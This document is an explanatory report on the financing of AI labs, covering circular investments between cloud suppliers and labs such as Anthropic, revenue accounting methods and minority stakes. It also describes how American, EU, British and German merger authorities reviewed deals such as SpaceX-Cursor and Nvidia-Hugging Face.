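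Anthropic owes the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found total commitments of $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus. The larger figure includes arrangements that depend on suppliers securing funding or buildings, and Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion as conditional or terminable. Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion of its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, which is about two-thirds of its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate.

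### Payments that go in a circle

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for 10% of a lab, valuing the lab at $100 billion. The lab then spends $8 billion on the investor's cloud.

| | Investor | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $10 billion for shares | $8 billion for computing |
| Receives | $8 billion for computing | $10 billion for shares |
| Net cash | −$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| Can report | $8 billion of sales | A $10 billion funding round |

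Both reports are accurate, but the net transfer is only $2 billion. A reader would be wrong to assume that the lab can spend the $10 billion wherever it likes, or that the $8 billion proves demand from a customer spending its own money.

The sales figure is more misleading if nobody else would have financed the lab, because the investor then in effect paid for its own sales. If the lab could have raised the money elsewhere and would still have chosen this cloud, it is an ordinary customer. Outsiders can rarely tell which case applies.

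Paired deals can also distort prices. If the shares in the example were really worth $9 billion and the computing $7 billion, each side would be overpaying the other by $1 billion. The net payment would still be $2 billion, but the lab's valuation would be overstated by 11% and the cloud company's sales to the lab by 14%. American accounting rules generally make a seller deduct an overpayment to its customer from its sales, but the fair price of a private lab is hard for an auditor to establish. There is no evidence that any of these companies padded prices this way, and independent investors who bought Anthropic shares in the same period provide some check on its valuation.

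Over their whole length, the contracts between Amazon and Anthropic are less circular than the example. Amazon's $18 billion would cover about a sixth of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend, so most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. In the short run they are more circular, because Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion before 2026, added about $10 billion this year, close to the contract's average annual spending of $11 billion. Amazon provides its remaining money in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity under the companies' supply agreements reaches set milestones.

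Some of these payments never involve cash. Amazon can choose to recover its loans when they fall due by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, or promises to pay later, as rent for equipment. Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom normally adds 9% annual interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Depending on how it accounts for the lease, Broadcom may report income from Anthropic long before it receives any money.

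### Gains on paper

If the lab in the example raises its next round at a $200 billion valuation, the investor's 10% stake is worth $20 billion before dilution from newly issued shares, and the investor books a $10 billion gain. The new round may be quite small, since a $5 billion investment at that valuation sets a price for everyone else's shares, although nobody knows whether the other shareholders could sell at that price.

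24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026) reports that Amazon's first-quarter profit included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its investment in Anthropic. Taxed at 21%, those gains would account for about $13 billion of the quarter's $30.25 billion net income. Without them, net income would have been about $17 billion, roughly what Amazon earned a year earlier.

By the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, including $146.2 billion for the loans, which had a face value of $6.2 billion. Anthropic recorded the same loans as a debt of $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less, because the two companies used different methods to estimate the value of an asset that did not yet trade. Amazon values its preferred shares separately, using the last observable price, which put them at $56.40 per ordinary share when the loans were valued at $79.44.

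A lab's rising value can also reduce its own reported profit. Anthropic owes Amazon loans that can convert into shares, so the debt grows as the shares become more valuable. Anthropic recorded a noncash charge of $94.3 billion for this over nine months. The same rise in value can therefore produce a gain for the investor and a loss for the lab, and neither shows how well the lab's business is doing. Operating results, which leave out these charges, are a better guide. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

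These holdings now have a market price. Anthropic closed its share offering in November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97. At that price Amazon's holdings would be worth about $338 billion, though selling them all would push the price down. A public price depends much less on what suppliers agree to pay for shares, but it still depends on investors believing in growth that the suppliers are helping to finance.

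Companies also use highly valued shares to buy other companies. SpaceX told buyers of its shares that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $15 billion a year in rent. That expected income probably supported the price of the shares SpaceX used to buy Cursor, so Anthropic probably helped SpaceX buy a competitor to Claude Code.

### Gross and net revenue

On 29 September, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) put the figure at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The difference came mainly from how OpenAI counted sales made through partners such as cloud companies, not from any lost sales.

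Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. The lab spends $30 on running the model.

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as a cost | $20 | None |
| Cost of running the model | $30 | $30 |
| Profit | $50 | $50 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 50% | 62.5% |

Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. American accounting rules allow both. According to Francine McKenna, an accounting professor Mills cites, the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

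The size of the gap also suggests that OpenAI's partners keep a large cut. If the whole $20 billion difference is their share and all $70 billion came through them, they would keep 29 cents of each dollar. Their actual cut would be larger, because OpenAI sells a great deal directly, for example through ChatGPT subscriptions.

Partner sales matter at least as much for Anthropic. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, according to EconoTimes. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of that, subtracting their share would lower Anthropic's revenue by about $1.6 billion, or 10%. Comparing Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue therefore overstates Anthropic's lead, or hides OpenAI's lead if OpenAI is ahead.

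Both OpenAI figures are also annualized, meaning they scale a recent month or quarter up to a full year rather than measure twelve months of revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected a rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. This forecast is easy to confuse with September's restated figure. At the end of November the rate was still about $50 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal.

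Adding up different companies' revenue can also count the same money twice. If the lab in the table rents the computers for its $30 of running costs from the same cloud company, that company reports $50 of revenue (its $20 share plus the $30 rent). The two companies together then report $150 from a customer who paid $100. This happens in every supply chain, so economists measuring the size of an industry subtract what its companies buy from one another. The AI revenue totals in headlines are seldom adjusted this way.

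### The case for financing customers

Defenders of these arrangements point out that Anthropic gets chips and electricity for the money it pays Amazon, and uses them to serve paying customers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, more than the roughly $20 billion in new investment it received from Google and Amazon this year, so those two suppliers were not its main source of money.

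Suppliers have long financed their customers. General Motors set up a lending company in 1919 to help people buy its cars. A supplier often knows a customer's business better than a bank does, and it can recover and reuse its equipment if the customer fails. Amazon and Google have a further reason to invest in Anthropic, which runs its models partly on chips that Amazon and Google designed. Anthropic has to adapt its software to those chips, and the chip designers have to build a lot of capacity before they know whether it will sell. A shared financial interest makes it less risky for each side to depend on the other.

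The best-known failure of supplier finance came after the internet boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, lent billions of dollars to young telecoms companies that bought its products. When many of them went bankrupt, Lucent lost both the loans and the customers. A cloud company that owns shares in a lab it supplies could likewise lose both its investment and a customer, and shares usually lose their value before loans do.

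Whether the AI companies are repeating this depends on what the labs' own customers do. As of June, Anthropic's customers had firmly committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn, far less than the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes three cloud providers regardless of use. The risk is also concentrated. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the yearly value of Anthropic's contract equals 39% of annual revenue at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, and about 23 times annual revenue at Nscale, a young data-centre company. Amazon could survive losing Anthropic's business, but Nscale in its present form probably could not.

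Circular arrangements, in which suppliers finance the labs that buy from them, are sound if outside customers eventually spend enough to pay for the capacity. Supplier finance makes it harder to tell whether they will, because it keeps a lab growing for a while even if customer spending falls short.

### How a stake softens rivalry

A company that owns part of a competitor loses a little whenever it takes a customer from that competitor. Suppose a company holds a right to 15% of a rival's profits. It cuts its price, and 30% of the customers it wins come from the rival, which had earned $10 on each of them. For every customer it wins, the company gives up

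0.15 × 0.30 × $10 = $0.45.

The stake works like an extra cost of 45 cents per new customer, so the company has slightly less reason to cut its price. If it owned the whole rival, the extra cost would be $3 per customer.

In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop argued that this calculation is only half of the analysis. They separated financial interest, the right to a share of profits, from corporate control, the power to decide what the company does. A stake in a rival changes only the holder's behavior unless it brings control, in which case it also changes the rival's behavior and can do more harm than a full merger.

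To see why, suppose the 15% holder can set the rival's price. If it raises that price, it loses only 15% of the profit on each customer the rival loses, but earns all the profit on those who move to its own product. The table uses a $10 margin and 30% diversion in both directions. Each figure is the cost that the company setting a price takes into account for each customer the price wins.

| Arrangement | Holder's own price | Rival's price |
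|---|---|---|
| No stake | $0 | $0 |
| 15% of profits, no control | $0.45 | $0 |
| 15% of profits, full control | $0.45 | $20 |
| Full merger | $3 | $3 |

If the holder loses $3 when the rival takes a customer from it, the rival must earn $20 from that customer for the holder to break even, because the holder receives only 15 cents of each dollar the rival earns. A holder with full control of the rival would therefore want it to do badly. In practice, full control by a small holder is rare because the other shareholders could sue. This incentive still explains why authorities worry about influence even when a stake is small.

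Google's position in Anthropic resembles the second row. With a 14% share of Anthropic's profits and the other figures unchanged, Google would give up 42 cents for each coding customer it won. The 30% diversion is plausible because JetBrains found that Claude Code was the main tool of 31% of professional developers, and about that share of Antigravity's new customers would come from Anthropic if Antigravity drew from its competitors in proportion to their shares. But the loss is small next to the $10 margin, and Google has a much larger interest in Gemini's success.

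A supply contract can soften rivalry in the same way. Suppose Google earned $4 of cloud profit on the computing that Anthropic used for each of its customers. With 30% diversion, Google would lose another $1.20 on average for each customer it won, more than it loses through its stake. But Anthropic's contract sets minimum payments, so unless its spending is above the minimum, it owes Google the same amount whether it keeps or loses a customer. The contract may therefore leave Google quite free to compete with Anthropic for customers, even though it looks like the tightest tie between them.

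SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, but it could lose the whole contract at 90 days' notice once the initial periods end. At full rate, the monthly rent is about eight times Cursor's monthly revenue after the purchase. If Grok Build took customers from Claude Code and slowed its growth, Anthropic would need less of SpaceX's computing. That gives SpaceX some reason not to compete too hard, although it has told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else. Anthropic and SpaceX depend on each other, which may help explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor.

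Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. As shareholders, they would gain if the two labs stopped undercutting each other. But they also supply the labs with computing, and they gain from low prices because customers then use more tokens and the labs need more computing. So far, competition between the two labs has lowered the price businesses pay per token.

Research on other industries has found that minority stakes can raise prices, but how often they do is unsettled. Nain and Wang found that prices and profit margins in American manufacturing rose after companies bought minority stakes in rivals, particularly in industries that are hard to enter. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found that ticket prices were higher on airline routes whose competing carriers shared the same large investors, but Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the airline data and rejected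 that conclusion. The manufacturing study is closer to Google's position because the buyers competed with the companies they bought into. However, none of these studies covers an industry where the investor also supplies its rival's most expensive input.

### Influence and information

Anthropic designed its shares to keep its strategic investors from controlling it. Most of these investors hold nonvoting shares. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust of financially disinterested people can elect most of the board. Because the rules for disclosing related parties depend on voting shares, they do not cover Google or Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors observes that Anthropic's largest relationships fall outside the sections of its prospectus meant for such ties.

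An investor without votes or a board seat can still have influence through contracts. A lab that expects another $5 billion from a supplier for reaching a capacity milestone has a reason to choose that supplier over a cheaper one. Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's technology reportedly helped stop OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf. Britain's competition authority treated influence as the central question when it examined several of these partnerships.

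The most detailed official study of such terms is a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American agencies that enforce competition law. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 the FTC had ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships.

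The staff found that, besides shares, the cloud companies had received rights to part of the lab's revenue, consultation on certain decisions, or some exclusivity, depending on the partnership. The contracts required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, which is the circular payment described above. The partners also shared technology and confidential business information.

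The report raised concerns that the partnerships could hurt competition by making it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, raising the cost to labs of switching cloud companies, and giving cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. All five commissioners voted to release the report, but Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman days later, objected to its discussion of possible harms.

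The second concern has changed because labs now depend less on any one cloud company. Anthropic buys from at least four large suppliers, including SpaceX, and OpenAI has added Oracle and Amazon to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates from an OpenAI income statement that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue had gone to Microsoft, so the newer contracts are a real change. But minimum payments make it easier for a lab to add a supplier than to leave one. Anthropic can send new work to SpaceX or Akamai, but it must keep making minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft until the 2030s.

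The concern about information is harder to assess from outside. A cloud company can infer a lab's plans from the capacity the lab reserves, and Google needs Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months to decide whether the conditions for its financing are met. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has been public since its listing, so that advantage has mostly gone, but its capacity plans remain private. Amazon knows how many of its chips Anthropic expects to use and when, and it also sells its own models and coding tools. An internal barrier between the staff who supply Anthropic and those who compete with it would limit the problem, but outsiders cannot check how well such barriers work.

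## How merger authorities review these deals

SpaceX had to give the US government time to object before it could complete its purchase of Cursor. In December 2025, the chip maker Nvidia took a $20 billion licence from the chip designer Groq and hired its leaders, apparently without that wait. The two deals had different legal forms, which often affect how merger rules apply. An authority therefore has to decide whether it may review a deal before considering whether the deal does harm.

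### From filing to court in the United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals to the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which decide between them who will handle each one. Since February 2026, the requirement has generally applied to deals above $133.9 million. Up to $535.5 million, it also depends on the size of the companies, while above that the price alone is usually enough. The $60 billion Cursor deal was far above both thresholds and was subject to the highest filing fee, about $2.5 million.

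The filing starts a 30-day waiting period, during which the companies must stay separate. Officials read the documents and often call customers and competitors. If officials take no further action, the companies may close the deal when the period ends. The buyer can also withdraw the filing and refile, which gives officials another 30 days.

Officials who still have concerns issue a second request, a demand for internal documents and data. The companies cannot close the deal until 30 days after both have complied, and the process often takes most of a year. In recent years the agencies have issued second requests in roughly 2% to 3% of notified deals.

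Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the government has to show that harm is probable, not that it has already happened. Under the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023), a deal can fail this test by creating a company that could limit its rivals' access to something they need. Officials look at whether the company could do that and whether it would gain from it, which is the calculation with m, M and diversion described earlier. They generally infer that a company has monopoly power, or nearly has it, if it holds more than half of the market for the thing its rivals need.

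On that measure, Cursor was an unlikely target. JetBrains found that 12% of professional developers used it at work, so a lab dropped from Cursor could still reach most programmers. SpaceX might also use its rental contract with Anthropic to hold back Claude Code, but Anthropic has at least three other large suppliers, and SpaceX would lose rent worth several times Cursor's revenue.

To block a deal, an agency has to persuade a federal judge. The government first offers evidence of probable harm, the companies respond, and the government then has to convince the judge based on all the evidence. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* notes that the agencies can also use the Sherman Act, which covers unreasonable agreements and monopolisation, and that states can challenge mergers under federal law.

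Vertical cases have been hard to win. The Justice Department failed to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, and the FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the game maker Activision in 2023. In both cases the buyer had offered contracts to keep supplying rivals, and the judges gave those offers weight. The FTC did better in challenging the purchase of the cancer-test company Grail by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. An appeals court found enough evidence of harm to competition in 2023, but sent the case back because the FTC had applied the wrong standard to Illumina's supply offer. Illumina then divested Grail.

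The end of the waiting period does not count as approval, so the agencies can still sue years later, as the FTC did in 2020 over Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram. The FTC lost that case in November 2025, partly because the judge looked at the competition Meta faced by then. A late challenge can use evidence of what happened after the deal, but the market may have changed, and the two businesses are harder to separate.

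### The American rules in 2026

The 2023 guidelines date from the Biden administration, and many lawyers expected its successor to drop them. On 18 February 2025, both agencies decided to keep them, though they called them "not perfect" (Reed Smith, *New FTC and DOJ leadership somewhat surprisingly sticks with 2023 Merger Guidelines*). *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reported in January 2026 that an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency with AI mergers because the field is so volatile.

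The notification form has changed more than the guidelines. A longer form, in use since February 2025, made companies describe where their products overlapped and how they supplied each other. A federal judge in Texas struck it down, and by late March the agencies were asking for comments on a possible replacement (Koenig, 2026, *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*). Companies went back to the old form, which mainly collects ownership details, revenue by industry and existing documents. SpaceX and Cursor probably used it, so they would not have had to explain in writing that Cursor bought models from SpaceX's competitors. Officials could easily learn this by other means, but the old form makes vertical problems easier to overlook in a 30-day review.

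The Justice Department has also introduced a narrower kind of second request and a model timetable. In Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, lawyers at Paul Weiss view the change as friendly to business. The Global Legal Post calls the current enforcers pragmatic and "deal-friendly" but adds that they remain committed to enforcing the law.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has moved all merger challenges into federal court and warned companies not to resist, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. The FTC could previously also try a merger before its own administrative judge. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the agency as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is. This matters for AI deals because a president can now influence both agencies, and the administration treats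 progress in AI as a national goal.

### How SpaceX and Cursor got through

No authority has given public reasons for letting SpaceX buy Cursor. That is normal in the United States, where the law keeps merger filings confidential and the agencies do not explain why they let a waiting period run out. The public record does not show which of the two agencies handled the deal.

The merger agreement of 16 June, included in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), gave the companies 20 business days to file, or until about 15 July. If they filed on 14 July, the 30-day waiting period would have ended on the night of 13 August, and they closed the deal on 14 August. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026), published on 13 August, is consistent with that timing.

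Only 59 days passed between signing and closing, though the companies could have filed before signing. Two full waiting periods would have taken 60 days, so SpaceX probably did not withdraw and refile. A full second request would have taken much longer. Officials most likely saw nothing in the first 30 days that they wanted to pursue.

The companies had prepared for a much slower review. They gave themselves 270 days to close, until March 2027, and could extend the deadline twice, by 90 days each time, if only antitrust approval was missing. If antitrust law had stopped the deal, SpaceX would have owed Cursor a $600 million termination fee and $3.4 billion for services under the compute agreement, $4 billion in total. It would have owed $10 billion if it had broken the agreement or failed to close, so Cursor carried part of the regulatory risk.

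SpaceX also needed clearance in some foreign countries, which the companies listed in a schedule they did not publish. Germany is probably one of them. If the buyer is large enough, Germany's ordinary test requires the target to have only €17.5 million of German sales, about 1% of Cursor's revenue at February's annual rate. If Germany did review the deal, it probably cleared it within a month by a short letter.

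Officials might have let the deal proceed because SpaceX's own coding tool was tiny, its models were behind the leaders, and programmers had several popular alternatives to Cursor. But a review of this kind could easily miss the disruption that came next. Merger officials mainly ask what the merged company will do to its rivals, and this disruption came from OpenAI, which was not a party to the deal. Two weeks after closing, OpenAI gave Cursor notice that it would stop supplying the company because it distrusted SpaceX. Market shares and margins don't measure that distrust. An official who had called OpenAI in July might have heard about it, but a court would probably not have blocked a merger because an independent supplier planned to stop selling.

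### Deals that fall outside the filing rules

Many purchases of developer tools are small enough to avoid notification. The sale of a software start-up for between $133.9 million and $535.5 million usually has to be notified only if the start-up has at least $26.8 million in assets or $267.8 million in sales. A lab that paid $300 million for a toolmaker with $15 million in assets and $40 million in sales would not have to file, even if all the lab's competitors used the tool.

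The buyers of Bun, Stainless and Astral did not announce prices, so outsiders cannot tell which of those deals exceeded the notification threshold. The agencies may investigate deals that did not require notification, and under the 2023 guidelines they may consider a series of small purchases together. But by the time they learn of a deal, the buyer may already have moved the engineers or decided to close the product, as Anthropic did with Stainless.

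Minority stakes can escape review because the filing duty covers only shares that carry votes in electing directors. An investor can buy billions of dollars of non-voting shares without notifying the authorities. Convertible loans do not count until the holder converts them into voting shares. Google and Amazon could therefore build stakes in Anthropic worth tens of billions of dollars without the review that a $600 million takeover would receive.

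Section 7 is broader than the filing duty because it covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock. The guidelines also cover the concerns that Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic raise about influence, weaker competition and the sharing of confidential information. No agency has sued over either stake.

Supply contracts between competitors, such as Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's computers or OpenAI's December agreement with SpaceX, are not mergers. The agencies issued guidelines in 2000 on how competitors may work together, but withdrew them at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines, with questions about joint licensing, conditional dealing and information sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In the meantime, companies that supply their rivals have little official guidance.

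Licence-and-hire deals, such as Google's with Windsurf, combine a non-exclusive licence with hiring staff. Neither counts as buying an asset, so a buyer can pay billions for both without having to notify merger authorities. An exclusive licence would count, because the seller could no longer use what it had licensed.

Under the filing rules, if companies structure a deal to avoid notifying it, officials may disregard the structure and apply the law to the deal's substance. They then consider why the companies chose that structure and whether the deal was in effect a takeover.

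### Nvidia's licence from Groq

The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq, in which Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired staff including Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, cites a New York Times report that officials opened the inquiry shortly after the deal and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

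Stanciuc explains that the case would be hard to prove because merger law generally looks for a change of control, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. Groq still exists and may license its designs to others. Nvidia's spokesperson defended the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs, but that defence does not explain why the companies chose this form.

The government's best argument would be that Groq kept the legal right to compete but lost most of the people who could design its next chip. This depends on the accuracy of December press reports that around nine in ten of its employees were moving to Nvidia. The case against Google's licence with Windsurf would be weaker, because Windsurf kept most of its staff and customers. Internal messages could matter even more than staff numbers, because a message about avoiding review would help show the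 purpose that the safeguard requires.

Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but probably would not force Nvidia to undo the deal. Fines for failing to notify run to just over $53,000 a day, so a company that should have filed on 24 December 2025 would owe about $18 million by early December 2026, less than a tenth of 1% of the $20 billion deal. A finding against Nvidia would still affect other buyers, because their lawyers could no longer assume that a non-exclusive licence avoids the notification requirement, and buyers that have to notify also have to wait before closing.

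According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials have also looked at whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of its scarce chips for buying its networking equipment and Groq processors. A case on those grounds would be about Nvidia's use of its market power and would not depend on whether the Groq licence was really a merger. In the most recent reports, from late October 2026, the inquiry was still open, and the department had neither sued nor announced a fine.

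### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia's next large deal was an ordinary purchase, so the Justice Department does not have to argue over whether it counts as an acquisition. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models and data. It will pay shareholders $11.9 billion and spend up to $1 billion on retaining employees, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The site hosts more than 3 million models and half a million datasets, and has 18 million developers as users.

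*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face's site to hurt its rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026).

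Nvidia could favor itself without removing anything from the site. It could make models that suit its chips easier to find or run, or support its competitors' chips late and badly. It could also see before anyone else which models developers are downloading. Nvidia has promised that the site will stay open and keep working with other chip makers and cloud companies. Developers also have some protection because anyone can copy an open model and host it elsewhere, though moving 18 million people to another site would be much harder.

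A coding tool is also a distribution point, so officials could have asked SpaceX the same questions about Cursor, and perhaps did. Only Nvidia's deal has drawn a reported inquiry, probably for two reasons. Nvidia already dominates the market for AI chips, whereas SpaceX was catching up in models. Hugging Face also has no rival of similar size outside China, while Cursor had at least three comparable or larger competitors.

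The inquiry was at an early stage in late October. 方 reported on 29 October that the department had announced neither a second request nor a challenge, though companies do not always disclose a second request immediately. Nvidia expects to close in the first half of 2027, which suggests it planned for a long review. SpaceX had expected to close within about three months.

The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to 鲍, it also covers Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD and Run:ai, which make software for managing groups of chips. The department declined to discuss the case with Reuters but said it would keep prioritizing "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That leaves some doubt about how far the department would go against the country's leading AI supplier, although the same administration chose to continue the investigation.

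### What European authorities decided

European authorities have published more about AI deals than American ones, but most of their decisions did not address whether the deals were harmful. The press often reported these decisions as clearances, but the table distinguishes between the two.

| Deal | Authority and date | Could it review the deal? | Did it find harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Britain, September 2024 | Yes | No |
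| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | No: below the thresholds | Not examined |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Germany, November 2024 | No: too little business in Germany | Not examined |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Britain, September 2024 | No: Anthropic too small in Britain | Not examined |
| Google and Anthropic | Britain, November 2024 | No: too little influence | Not examined |
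| Microsoft and OpenAI | Britain, March 2025 | No: no new change of control | Not examined |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | European Commission, December 2024 | Yes: Italy referred it | No |

### The European Union

The European Commission reviews a deal if the companies together have worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in EU sales. An alternative test has lower figures but requires sales in at least three member states. Start-ups often fall below such thresholds because they become valuable long before they sell much. Cursor may have been below the main test's €250 million threshold. Its revenue was running at about $2 billion a year in February, but it had earned less than that over the previous twelve months. Even with $2 billion in sales, it would have needed about 15% of them to come from the EU to reach the threshold.

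From 2021 the Commission got around its thresholds by encouraging national authorities to refer important deals to it, including ones they had no power to review themselves. It used this method to review Illumina's purchase of Grail, which had no sales in Europe, and prohibited the deal in 2022. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national authorities cannot refer deals they have no power to review, and the Commission had to drop the case.

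Because of the judgment, the Commission never reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an AI start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its models. Seven member states had asked the Commission to look at the deal, but all of them withdrew their requests after the judgment. The Commission nevertheless said it regarded the hiring and the licence together as a merger under EU law. A licence-and-hire deal can therefore fall under EU merger rules if the start-up has enough sales.

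Minority stakes are more likely to escape merger review. EU merger rules apply only if an investor gains control, meaning decisive influence over the company's strategy. The Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. An investor holding 14% of Anthropic in non-voting shares would be further from control than Microsoft was.

Some countries, including Italy, Ireland, Sweden and Denmark, have filled part of the gap by giving their authorities call-in powers, which let them demand a filing for a deal below their usual thresholds. The Illumina judgment allows a country to refer a deal to the Commission if it has properly called it in. Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. The Commission found that Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre graphics chips but that Run:ai had no significant position in its own market and customers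 had alternatives, so it approved the deal without conditions. Nvidia challenged the referral in court in 2025.

The same route could bring Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face before the European Commission, even if Hugging Face's European sales are small. Separately, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a national authority can treat a dominant company's purchase as an abuse of dominance if no merger authority reviewed it.

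The Commission began rewriting its merger guidelines in May 2025 and planned to adopt the new ones by the end of 2026. The current guidelines date from 2004 for deals between competitors and 2008 for others. Officials use the guidelines to judge deals that reach them, so even strict ones would not extend review to start-up acquisitions below the thresholds.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can examine deals that give an investor much less influence. It needs to find only "material influence", meaning the ability to affect a company's policy. A 15% share of the votes may be enough, or less if the investor has other sources of influence, such as a board seat or an important contract. The deal must also be sufficiently connected to Britain, which at the time of the AI cases meant that the target had British sales above £70 million, or that the two companies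 together supplied at least 25% of some product in Britain and the deal increased their share. The sales threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025.

The CMA found that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Under British law, a team that moves together with its know-how can count as a business even if the old company survives, and the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring and licence this way. It found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of British use and its models were not a strong constraint on larger developers. This is the only British decision in the table that addresses harm.

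The CMA never had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million and the two companies' combined share was too small for the deal to qualify for review. In Google's case, it found that Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic and its supply contract did not give it material influence.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, too long ago to review. Gaining actual control would have counted as a new merger, but the CMA found that Microsoft had not done so, partly because OpenAI relied less on Microsoft for computing power by January 2025. Joel Bamford, who ran the CMA's merger work, said the decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health".

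The CMA might reach a different decision on Amazon with today's figures. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, and the £100 million threshold is about 0.2% of that. Once the size test covers a full year of revenue near this level, Anthropic will almost certainly meet it. The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon's loans, investments and chip contracts give it material influence, a question it left open in 2024. It would also need a new event to review, since it normally has four months from when a deal becomes public. Amazon's additional investment in 2026 might qualify if it increased Amazon's influence.

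### Germany

Since 2017, Germany has had a merger test designed for expensive start-ups. A buyer may have to notify the competition authority of a deal worth more than €400 million if the target does substantial business in Germany, even if it has hardly any sales. Users can count as business, so a target with a free product can meet the test.

In November 2024, the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger under German law because Microsoft had hired nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. Microsoft had reportedly paid about $650 million, which was above Germany's deal-value threshold for merger review. But Inflection had too little activity in Germany at the time of the deal, so the authority could not review whether it harmed competition.

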